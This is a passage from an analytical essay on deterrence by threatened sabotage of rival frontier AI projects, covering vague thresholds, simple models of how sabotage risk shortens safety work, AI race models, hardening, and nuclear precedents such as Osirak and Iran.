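The difference may become important as developers build more of their largest sites abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm rivals may pay increasing attention to data centers. By striking a site in a third country, a threatener could damage the developer's project without attacking the developer's homeland. It would be more willing to order such a strike, and its threat would be easier to believe. But the strike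 would be less frightening, and a developer with enough computing at home could accept the loss and continue. The threat would be strongest if the developer had moved an essential part of the project abroad, in which case it would work mainly by denial. Even then, the threatener could not be sure of a mild response, because a host such as Bahrain has American forces on its soil. A strike that killed some of them would put the American government under much the same pressure as an attack at home.

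## What unclear thresholds add to the threat

A threatener also has to decide how much to tell the developer about its threshold, the point in the project at which it would act. No government has publicly set such a threshold for a rival's AI. Supporters of MAIM argue that a partly unclear threshold can still deter. Vagueness about intentions does not by itself create the kind of risk Schelling described, though some writers treat deliberate vagueness as an application of his idea.

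### Three things the developer may not know

The developer may be unsure whether the threatener would act, at what point it would act, and what would follow if it did. Only the last is a matter of chance in Schelling's sense, because neither government fully controls it. The threatener decides whether and at what point to act. Schelling thought it could make sense to keep an enemy uncertain, but not about one's own motivation, which the enemy may be able to guess.

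Writers often fail to distinguish between these uncertainties. Mazzone (2025) describes American "calculated ambiguity", the policy of not specifying when the United States would use nuclear weapons, as Schelling's concept in practice. But that policy mainly leaves an enemy unsure what a president would choose.

In his critique of MAIM for MIRI, David Abecassis notes that the United States is deliberately unclear about how it would respond to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but that the implied threshold for a response is the start of a large-scale attack. By contrast, an AI developer threatened with sabotage might know neither whether the threatener would act nor what would provoke it.

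Each added doubt reduces the risk the developer sees. In an earlier example, an even chance of sabotage and a 20 percent chance that sabotage would lead to war combined to give a 10 percent risk of war. If the developer thinks the sabotage is equally likely to come at any of ten steps, its next step carries a risk of only 1 percent.

The distinction is less sharp when a government does not know its own threshold. If its leaders have not agreed on one, the timing of an attack may depend on who is in the room when the intelligence arrives, which is one of the sources of chance that Schelling listed. But the indecision has to be real, because a government that has privately decided not to act creates no such risk by sounding undecided.

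### Why AI development has no natural threshold

Even nuclear programs advance by degrees. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats the capacity to build a bomb as a spectrum, with uranium mining and a research reactor near one end and large-scale enrichment near the other. Still, a nuclear program includes some recognizable events. Altman and Miller, who study how states exploit the weaknesses of different nuclear red lines, give the examples of enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one.

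AI development has fewer such events. Delaney points out that if Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would not lose its power just because the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. A project's danger depends on the gap between the two sides' AI, and therefore partly on the threatener's own progress, which the developer can't fully see.

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the threshold. The developer must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, and the threatener must be able to explain the threshold clearly beforehand and see when the developer crosses it. The other four are that the threatener has the means to act, that it has the will to act, that the penalty outweighs the gains, and that the developer responds to costs and benefits.

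Fully automated AI research comes closest to meeting the first condition, because many people expect it to be the route to superintelligence. Hendrycks has suggested a threshold of thousands of AI systems doing such research. He thinks the research would take months and be visible enough to disrupt. Abecassis objects that the process could move too fast for a rival to detect and stop, and that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automation and superintelligence.

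Even with that much time, the threatener might struggle to say when the research had become fully automated. AI systems take over the work gradually, and a company could keep a few people approving experiments and deny that it had crossed the threshold.

Computing power is easier to observe. Abecassis would prefer a threshold based on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, though he accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits. Delaney notes that a country could add computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. The threatener could address this by setting a specific limit, but a developer might then stay just below it and continue the dangerous work by using better algorithms to get more from the same chips.

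The original MAIM proposal also describes critical abilities, including sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology. Abecassis thinks measured abilities make poor thresholds because AI models improve broadly. A company that makes its model better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve the model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to follow all this.

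AI models could easily cross such a threshold without drawing a response. Their hacking ability, for example, is improving quickly, so a rival that had privately considered some level of it intolerable may already have had to act or move its threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether any government has faced that choice.

An earlier threshold gives the threatener more time but makes its threat less believable. In the starting case, the threatener loses 40 if the project succeeds, so it will accept a 25 percent risk of war for sabotage that works half the time. If a large new data center has only a one in four chance of leading to that loss, the expected loss is 10, and the threatener will accept only about a 5 percent risk. The developer can see that few governments would risk a war over a building that might never produce anything dangerous.

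### Power grids and stray aircraft

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. They describe it as shaping a rival's perception of risk, which a state can do with exact red lines, deliberate ambiguity or continuing talks. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people with undefined words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone, but they think governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through detailed discussions.

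The comparison with power grids is weaker than it looks. Few governments have much reason to black out American cities in peacetime, so the threat may explain little of their restraint, whereas an AI developer has a strong reason to continue. A large blackout is also obvious, while AI research becomes more automated gradually. And states do prepare for attacks without crossing the threshold, as the United States did when it planted malware in Russia's grid without cutting the power.

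Delaney compares unclear thresholds to the situation with Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has defined what they would have to do for a NATO country to shoot one down, but he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it were sure that no NATO country ever would. He is probably right, which suggests that a vague threat can limit a rival's behavior without stopping it. But a country that shoots down an intruder acts in its own airspace, while a threatener that sabotages a data center attacks another country's territory, so the developer has more reason to doubt that the threatener would act on a borderline case.

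A government can also make its response depend on the purpose of a move. In the 1950s the United States said it might or might not respond to a Chinese attack on Quemoy, a small island held by Taiwan's government, depending on whether the attack was part of an assault on Taiwan itself. Schelling pointed out that if China believed this, it was up to China to design a visibly limited attack. A threatener could similarly tolerate large data centers unless they were part of a bid for superintelligence. But the same chips can be used for such a bid or for more modest aims, so a developer with modest aims would have trouble proving that its aims were modest.

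### What each quiet step suggests

Schelling compared advancing in small steps to the behavior of a child told not to go in the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single movement seems worth punishing. A state can also probe a threshold and call the intrusion an accident if it meets resistance. If nobody objects, it has set a precedent and can go further.

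How well a vague threshold resists this depends on whether the developer believes the threshold exists. Suppose the project has ten steps, and the developer is certain that the threatener will act at one of them but thinks each is equally likely. The first step has a 10 percent chance of triggering a response. If nothing happens, nine possible steps remain, so the chance at the second step rises to about 11 percent. If nine steps pass without a response, the threshold must be at the tenth.

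Now suppose the developer thinks there is only an even chance that any threshold exists. The danger at the first step is 5 percent. Each step that doesn't trigger the threat leaves fewer possible thresholds, which makes the next step more dangerous. But it also makes the developer more confident that the threatener is bluffing, which nearly cancels out the increase.

| Step | Danger if a threshold surely exists | Danger if there was at first an even chance of one | Developer's belief, in the even-chance case, that a threshold exists |
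|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 6% | 41% |
| 7 | 25% | 7% | 29% |
| 10 | 100% | 9% | 9% |

The danger of a response at the tenth step is the chance that the threshold is there, divided by the chance that the developer has got that far without a response. This is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. At the start, the danger over the whole project is 50 percent. A developer that planned all ten steps together might therefore never begin, but one that decides on each step separately never faces a danger above about 9 percent. The risk of war is lower still if only some responses lead to war. If one in five does, the risk is 1 percent at the first step and less than 2 percent at the tenth.

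Schelling's own mechanism does not weaken in this way. If each step sets off a chance device with a known 10 percent risk of disaster, nine steps without disaster don't change the risk of the tenth. With an unclear threshold, the developer is trying to learn a fact about the threatener, and each step that draws no response is evidence about that fact.

A threatener could try to restore some of the chance. Schelling suggested that a state unable to build a reliable trip wire may get a similar effect from an occasional booby trap placed at random, by earning a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably. A developer would then learn less from each step that draws no attack. But to earn that reputation, the threatener would have to attack some projects it could have tolerated, and each attack on a nuclear-armed rival would risk war.

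A certain but hidden threshold also has a drawback. In the first version of the example, a developer willing to accept up to a 30 percent danger at any one step would take the first seven steps, with a 70 percent chance of provoking a response along the way. If it had known where the threshold was, it could have stopped one step short.

### When a vague warning becomes a commitment

Governments often prefer vague threats because they want to stay free to do nothing. Sagan argued in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (2000) that a vague threat may leave them less free than they expect. He was criticizing hints by the United States that it might answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. He thought such hints can deter because a president who has made them would feel pressure to act on them to protect his own and the country's reputation. But if the enemy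 attacks anyway, the same pressure, which Sagan called the commitment trap, may lead the president to use nuclear weapons when he would otherwise have chosen not to.

His main example is Kennedy, who warned in September 1962, before American planes had found the missiles in Cuba, that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there. Kennedy did not say what he would do. The warning came too late to prevent the deployment, because the Soviet government had already decided to send the missiles, but it made Kennedy feel obliged to respond. In October he told his advisers that he should have said in September that "we don't care", but that having promised not to allow the missiles, he would run greater risks by doing nothing.

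The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagreed with Sagan, in a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He asked how there could be a trap if nobody had promised a nuclear response, and doubted that a president would use nuclear weapons for the sake of reputation. *Correspondence* restates Sagan's position that the problem arises whether leaders state the threat ambiguously or clearly. Kennedy's experience supports Sagan on military action in general, but it can't show that a president would go as far as using nuclear weapons to protect a reputation. If Tertrais is right, the threatener remains free not to act, but the developer has less reason to fear the threat.

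The 1991 Gulf War shows how hard it is to know whether a vague threat has worked. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or supported terrorism against the coalition. Iraq did not use the weapons, but it set fire to the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks. Iraqi officials later said that fear of nuclear retaliation had restrained them, though Sagan thought they had reasons to exaggerate this. Bush had privately ruled out a nuclear response. His colleagues revealed this in their memoirs, so Sagan expected that later presidents would have to make more explicit threats to be believed.

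Vagueness is also hard to maintain. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, which went further than official policy. In an AI dispute, a similar remark by one general could set a threshold that the government never chose. In a later essay, Sagan proposed replacing ambiguous threats of nuclear retaliation for biological attacks and cyberattacks with deterrence by denial, so the policy behind Hendrycks and Khoja's power-grid comparison is disputed.

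### When the developer is vague too

Some research on strategic ambiguity is instead about whether a state should hide its strength. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modeled a small state that may have acquired advanced weapons and a big power that must decide whether to attack. Some leaders of the big power would attack in any case and some never would. Opportunistic leaders would attack a small state they knew was unarmed, but an armed state can deter them unless they think its leader is especially dangerous.

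If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed state is exposed to the opportunists and has a strong reason to arm. If it can refuse inspections, the opportunists' doubt about whether it is armed protects it, so it has less reason to pay for weapons. Ambiguity can therefore reduce the spread of weapons and sometimes leave both sides better off. But opportunists may also attack an armed state that they would have left alone if they had known it was armed.

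The benefit probably does not carry over to an AI developer. In the model, doubt protects the small state because the opportunists prefer weak victims. Under MAIM, a threatener attacks because it thinks a project is advanced, so a developer that hides a modest project may provoke the attack it fears. Something similar happened to Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s. Baliga and Sjöström cite evidence that Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about this because he thought his enemies would be more likely to attack if they were sure he had none. The United States invaded in 2003.

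A developer may also have reasons both to show its progress and to hide it. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a state with one enemy that would attack it if it were weak and another that would attack to stop it from becoming strong. The state's best choice can be to stay ambiguous about its strength, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. If the threatener's threshold is also unclear, a developer that wants to reassure the threatener doesn't know what it would have to show.

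### Where vagueness helps the threatener

Vagueness helps most when the developer already believes that a threshold exists and is unsure only where it is. The threatener can then keep the developer from working right up to the threshold. The threatener can also narrow the range of possible thresholds. If it convinces the developer that it will tolerate the first seven of the ten steps, any threshold must lie among the last three. A developer who sees a 50 percent chance that a threshold exists then faces a danger of about 17 percent at the eighth step and, if there has been no response, 20 percent at the ninth and 25 percent at the tenth. The lack of response to the first seven steps no longer suggests a bluff, because nobody expected one. The drawback is that the developer can take those steps without fear.

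An early, limited response can also show that a threshold exists. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, expects the developer to learn from the first acts of sabotage which kinds of work its rival will not accept. This works only if the developer notices the sabotage and connects it to a particular activity, so the threatener would have to give up secrecy.

A developer may also fear unknown odds more than the calculations above assume. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models American policy on Taiwan using Ellsberg's work on choices in which people don't know the probabilities. Under an ambiguous policy, China is deterred as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan invests in its own defense as if the United States would not. A cautious developer might similarly act as though its next step would cross the threshold. But part of the benefit of ambiguity in this model is that it keeps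 Taiwan from relying on American help, and a dispute between a threatener and a developer may involve no such third party.

The developer is more likely to test a vague threshold when it can advance in small steps that each bring some profit, and when it already doubted the threat. AI development often works this way, since companies can sell each new model. The threatener is more likely to attack by mistake when it can't see the project clearly and its earlier warnings have made inaction embarrassing. It may then attack a project that posed no real danger, while the developer believes it has stayed within the limits.

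American policy toward Iran ran into both problems. In 2021 an American envoy warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances came "too close for comfort", a phrase that Brewer and Miller quote in *A Redline for Iran?* Iran kept expanding its program. The United States and Israel attacked it in June 2025 and began a wider campaign in 2026. Iran might have moved faster without the warnings, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear-armed developer would have more reason to think a similarly vague warning was a bluff, and whoever made the threat would risk much more by carrying it out.

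## How threats of sabotage change a rival's speed, secrecy and safety work

A developer that fears sabotage can stop, carry on as before, slow down, hide the project, protect it, spread it over more sites, or try to finish before anyone attacks. Some of these responses make an accident with the AI more likely, even though one reason for making the threat is the fear that the developer will lose control of its AI.

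### What each response costs

| Response | Cost in time | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The project ends, and competitors may catch up | No accident from this project |
| Slow down | Delay, during which sabotage may still come | More time for safety work |
| Hide | Some delay, because fewer people and sites can take part | Fewer outsiders can check the work |
| Harden | Months or years of construction and repairs | Less theft and tampering, but it takes up skilled staff |
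| Disperse | Slower training across distant sites | More places to guard and monitor |
| Rush | None | Less testing before each step |

Hiding a project probably harms safety more than it first appears to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes his company Anthropic's strategy as publishing safety methods that competitors can copy and giving the public detailed analyses of risk. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. A secret project could do little of this.

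Anthropic's recent decisions give some idea of how much time and staff hardening takes, although the company was not responding to a threat from a foreign state. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, adds that over 100 more technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several who led work on making the models more capable. Here, security and safety work both gained staff while model development slowed. A developer afraid of losing a race might instead move staff from safety to security.

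### Why a constant threat encourages haste

A simple model shows how the fear of sabotage can shorten safety work. It is illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

The developer can finish its project whenever it likes, but there is a chance p that the finished AI causes an accident. Safety work lowers p at a rate of k per month. Meanwhile, sabotage ends projects at a steady rate of h per month, so the project survives t months of safety work with probability e^(−ht). Success is worth 1 to the developer, an accident costs it L, and a sabotaged project is worth nothing. Finishing after t months is therefore worth, on average,

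e^(−ht) × [1 − (1 + L)p].

Another month of safety work has a cost and a benefit. The developer risks losing the project, which costs it about h[1 − (1 + L)p]. It also lowers the accident risk by about kp, which is worth (1 + L)kp. It should keep working on safety while the benefit is larger and finish once the two are equal, which happens at

p = h / ((1 + L)(h + k)).

This accident risk rises with h. The more the developer fears sabotage, the less safety work it does.

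The table is based on the assumptions that the accident risk starts at 30 percent, that safety work lowers it at a rate of 10 percent a month, and that an accident would harm the developer four times as much as success would benefit it.

| Rate of sabotage per month | Months of safety work | Accident risk on finishing | Chance of finishing before sabotage | Overall chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
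| 1% | 28 | 1.8% | 76% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 15 | 6.7% | 47% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 11 | 10% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 6 | 16% | 8% | 1.3% |

With these numbers, finishing is worse than giving up while the accident risk is above 20 percent, so even a very frightened developer would do about four months of safety work. After that, the threat pushes it to finish early.

As the rate of sabotage rises, the overall chance of an accident (last column) more than doubles before it falls. It peaks when the rate is about 8 percent a month, and doesn't return to its original level until the rate is nearly 40 percent. Heavy sabotage eventually makes accidents rarer because a sabotaged project can't cause one, even though any project that does get through is more dangerous. Leaving aside the risk of war, a threatener that is afraid of accidents would do better with either very little sabotage or a great deal of it.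 A moderate amount is the worst choice, and it may be the amount that most states could manage against a well-protected rival.

The threat does make the project less attractive. The average value of carrying on falls from 0.69 at a 1 percent rate to 0.31 at 5 percent and 0.17 at 10 percent. But it never reaches zero, so sabotage alone would not make this developer stop unless the project also cost a lot to run. Again, it is hard to stop a determined developer with a threat of pure denial, and here the threat also makes the developer less careful.

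If h were zero, the developer in this model would work on safety forever, which no real company would do. The 1 percent row is best read as the ordinary pressure to finish, such as the chance that a competitor finishes first. The rows below add the risk of sabotage to that pressure.

The model probably overstates the effect, because much sabotage would delay a project without ending it. If an attack stopped training for six months while safety work continued, the accident risk would fall by about 45 percent. This is the strongest argument that sabotage makes AI safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the danger of losing control of AI as medium if states threaten each other's projects, and high if the United States races to build advanced AI first or governments mostly leave companies alone. It lists slower AI development as an advantage of the sabotage scenario.

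That benefit depends on what the developer does with the delay. It might spend the time rebuilding and then hurry to catch up. Safety researchers often need the same computers, so an attack could delay their work too. If threats of sabotage halved the speed of safety work, a developer facing a 5 percent rate would finish with an accident risk of 10 percent instead of 6.7 percent.

Waiting may also achieve less than the model assumes. *Against racing to AGI* describes an argument from supporters of racing that researchers need more capable AI systems to study, and eventually to help them, before they can learn how to keep such systems under control. If this is right, some safety work can't be done early, and a threat does less harm by shortening the early stages. It would do more harm by shortening the final stage, when capable systems are available and the developer is most afraid of losing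 them.

### Threats aimed at dangerous work

In this model, the developer hurries because it faces the same danger of sabotage whether it is careful or reckless. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend tying threats to especially risky methods, such as fully automated AI research. Safety work would then reduce the danger of both sabotage and accidents.

Suppose the rate of sabotage starts at 10 percent a month, but nine of those ten points shrink in proportion to the accident risk. The developer then spends 22 months on safety work and finishes with an accident risk of 3.3 percent, compared with 11 months and a risk of 10 percent if the sabotage rate stayed at 10 percent. The threat still does some harm, because finishing the project ends the danger of sabotage, which gives the developer some reason to finish early. With a constant sabotage rate of only 1 percent, the developer would have reduced the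 accident risk to 1.8 percent.

The incentive reverses if the threat targets the risky step itself. Suppose the sabotage rate is only 1 percent a month during preparation, but the threatener watches for the final step and sabotages it with a probability five times the accident risk. A developer that went ahead at a 10 percent accident risk would then have an even chance of losing everything. Its best choice is to work on safety for about 34 months and accept an accident risk of just under 1 percent, which is lower than it would have accepted without this kind of threat.

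A threat works better when the developer can avoid it right away by changing its behavior. If the threatener said it would keep up a 10 percent rate of sabotage until the accident risk fell to 2 percent, the developer would need 27 months to get there. The project would have only about a 7 percent chance of surviving that long, so the developer would do better to ignore the standard and rush.

A threat of sabotage can make a rival more careful only if the threatener can tell careful work from reckless work. It would need to know whether people still review what the AI systems design, how much testing the developer does before each new step, whether it holds back models that fail the tests, and when it is about to begin the dangerous step. Satellites can't show any of this. Spies might, but the developer would have to know that they were reporting accurately, because its caution protects it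 only if the threatener knows about it.

Mistakes by the threatener quickly weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the threatener means to sabotage reckless work at a rate of 10 percent a month and careful work at 1 percent, but mistakes each for the other 30 percent of the time. The developer then faces a rate of 7.3 percent if it is reckless and 3.7 percent if it is careful, so being careful lowers the rate by 3.6 percentage points instead of 9. If the threatener is wrong half the time, being careful doesn't lower the rate at all.

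The developer could let the threatener inspect its project, but that would show a rival its methods and perhaps its weak points. The threatener also needs a precise enough form of sabotage. A cyber operation might disrupt one dangerous training run, while a missile would also destroy the safety team's computers.

### What a three-month wait would cost

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November 2026 he proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. Evaluators at the nonprofit METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

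The proposal is aimed at AI companies and is not about sabotage, but it is a safety measure with a known length, so the model can be used to estimate the chance that a developer under threat would lose its project during the wait. At a sabotage rate of 5 percent a month, that chance is about 9 percent for a 60-day wait, about 14 percent for a 90-day wait, and a little over 2 percent for Anthropic's 14 days. The wait would apply to each major new AI model, so the chance over two 90-day waits would be about 26 percent.

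Waiting 90 days to do safety work would lower the developer's accident risk by about a quarter. The developer should accept the wait only if that risk is above about 7.7 percent when the rate of sabotage is 5 percent, or above about 2.1 percent when the rate is 1 percent. A developer that put its accident risk at 5 percent would therefore find the wait worthwhile under the weaker threat but too dangerous under the stronger one.

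These figures are upper limits in one sense, because the wait does not stop all work. According to Parekh, Anthropic's version lets safety and security teams use the new model from the first day, and bars its use only in research meant to make future models more capable. The company could presumably continue that research with older models, so a 90-day wait might delay the finished system by less than 90 days.

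Sabotage would add to existing pressure. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China is seldom more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of a lead that size. Amodei also thinks that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If China threatened to sabotage American projects, opponents of the wait could argue that it gave China three more months to attack.

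A threatener that mainly feared an accident could promise not to sabotage a company during such a wait. This would bring the disadvantage of waiting back toward its usual level. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would make it easier to tell whether a company was waiting, though a foreign government might not trust evaluators its rival had approved.

### Races without sabotage, and with it

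Economists and AI researchers have modeled the AI race, but most of their models leave out sabotage. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random level of skill and chooses its level of safety. A team's score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

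The model's results depend heavily on enmity, meaning how bad each team thinks it would be for another to succeed. Suppose two teams don't know how skilled either of them is, and skill varies over the same range as safety. If each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, which is full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each thinks it would be half as bad, both choose complete safety and the chance is zero. With five teams and full enmity, the chance rises to 80 percent. Governments that threaten to attack each other's projects are unlikely to become less hostile to each other's success, so according to this model the threats should make the race more dangerous.

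Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams learn how skilled they are. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. This suggests that secrecy might make a race safer.

A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives the opposite result. Two firms can change their speed at any time, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low and hold back without government intervention if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats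 can build a larger lead before the other responds.

The two models differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. AI companies release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems closer to reality. If so, threats that drive projects into hiding would remove one of the conditions for mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are more likely to hold back when they care more about future profits. A constant chance of sabotage would make future profits worth less to both firms, which favors racing. Fudenberg and Koh study firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

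Fear of disaster does not always make a country more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to be first in which the shared danger does not affect either side's decision. If a catastrophe would hurt a country just as much whoever caused it, the country avoids none of that harm by letting its rival go first. Safety testing slows a project down, so a government that sees coming second as infinitely bad will remove the safeguards. A serious threat of sabotage may encourage that view, because the developer can infer that other governments also think the prize is decisive.

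Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, give a condition for when caution can last. Two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated program. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either has accelerated. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. Both countries will accelerate, whatever the other does, if

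(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 25 percent, the left side is 20. If c is 15, both countries accelerate, even though both would be better off if neither did. If c is 30 and both countries are being careful, neither has a reason to accelerate. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, so they need a way to reassure each other.

This model does not include sabotage, but a threat of sabotage could change x. A threat that applied equally to careful and accelerated programs would not change x, but one that applied only to accelerated programs would raise it by improving the careful country's chances. Raising x to 40 percent would cut the left side from 20 to 8, so mutual caution could last even with c at 15. If x rose above 50 percent, a country would do better to be careful even against a rival that was racing. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice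 to aim threats at the riskiest methods, provided the threatener can recognize them.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by another RAND author (Root, 2026), gives a reason to doubt that governments would be so selective. In its model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but in the basic version each does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes the accumulating dangers of AI itself, such as misuse and loss of control. Until governments take those dangers seriously, a developer in such a world could expect sabotage however carefully it worked, so it would have little reason to slow down.

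### Whether hardening helps or harms

Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening helps the threatener, because it takes away from the developer's research and reveals its intentions. They add that closing all the current weak points would take so much time and effort that the developer would become much less competitive. They also want states to agree not to harden their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues say that rivals could sabotage a hardened project during its long construction.

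The claimed slowdown is plausible, and Anthropic's six-week delay is consistent with it. But a developer may accept the delay. In the model, it would give up nearly 16 months of building to cut the rate of sabotage from 5 to 1 percent a month, even if no safety work took place in that time. The developer would then do 28 months of safety work instead of 15, and would finish much later with a much lower risk of an accident. A threatener that feared an accident should welcome this, but one that feared the developer would dominate the world would face a slower project that it could no longer easily stop.

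Hardening is also weak evidence of hostile intentions, because peaceful developers have good reasons to do it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that threats of sabotage can keep the peace only if security is strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing AI models, but weak enough for rival governments to see the projects and sabotage them. It isn't clear that such a level of security exists. AI-run hacking is making it harder to find, because many others may soon be able to exploit a weakness that a foreign intelligence agency can use.

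Some analysts want the United States to harden its AI projects for the sake of stability. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the country's AI infrastructure, actively defending it and building spare capacity, so that nobody could expect a preemptive strike to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, as part of a strategy that tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. Mazarr combines hardening with a formal promise not to attack China's projects, which might make the hardening look less aggressive. He praised ChatGPT's summary of his proposal, which says that threats of disruption may encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability".

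The disagreement is partly about what happens after a developer hardens its project against sabotage. If the burden of hardening makes the developer give up, the threat has worked. If the developer continues, the threatener loses its milder options first, because good security stops spies and hackers more easily than it stops missiles. The threatener must then accept the project or consider a strike, and it will know less about the target.

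### Iraq after 1981 and Iran since 2025

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear programs. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, which did not require a large reactor that aircraft could hit. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path but also set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Foreign governments missed most of that program until inspectors entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

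Iraq rushed its bomb program only near the end, after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition began to assemble against it. The government then started a crash effort to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection, but the war ended the effort before it succeeded. In 1992 the arms control analyst Gary Milhollin reported that inspectors thought Iraq's bomb design was dangerously unstable, and that one of them would not have wanted to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk. Inexperience may explain this flaw better than haste does, but a secret program also has few people who can point out such a flaw.

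Iran hid and hardened its nuclear program before anyone bombed it. It built a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western leaders revealed the plant in 2009. Burying the plant protected it from most weapons but did not rule out an attack. In June 2025 the United States struck it with 30,000-pound bombs designed for such targets.

Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location or condition of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. There was no clear public sign that Iran rushed to build a bomb before the second campaign began in February 2026. The wider war makes it hard to tell how much of Iran's behavior since then is a response to attacks on its nuclear sites.

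Both countries needed rare materials and specialized plants that took years to replace. A large AI developer could probably recover faster, because it can keep copies of its models and rent or buy other computers. The two cases provide little evidence about safety work, but they suggest that attacks make a program harder to see, even when they set it back. If attacks did the same to AI projects, a threatener that wanted to punish only reckless research would no longer know which research was reckless.

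## How sabotage could start a war that neither side intended

Attacks tend to push projects into hiding, so rival governments have to guess more about them. The developer may mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage, and the threatener may mistake ordinary progress for a breakout (a final rush to superintelligence). Either mistake can cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side's leaders intended.

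Nobody fully controls this danger, as Schelling's mechanism requires. But the danger gives the developer a reason to comply only if complying would reduce it, and many of these mistakes could happen whether or not the developer complied.

### Breakdowns that look like attacks

Large training runs break down often. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. It traced roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta had earlier reported at least 35 manual restarts in two months while training OPT on about 1,000 chips. If a cluster of 100,000 chips failed at the same rate per chip as the Llama 3 cluster, its training would stop about every half hour. A few of the Llama 3 failures came from chips that gave wrong results without any error message, which is roughly what covert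 sabotage might look like.

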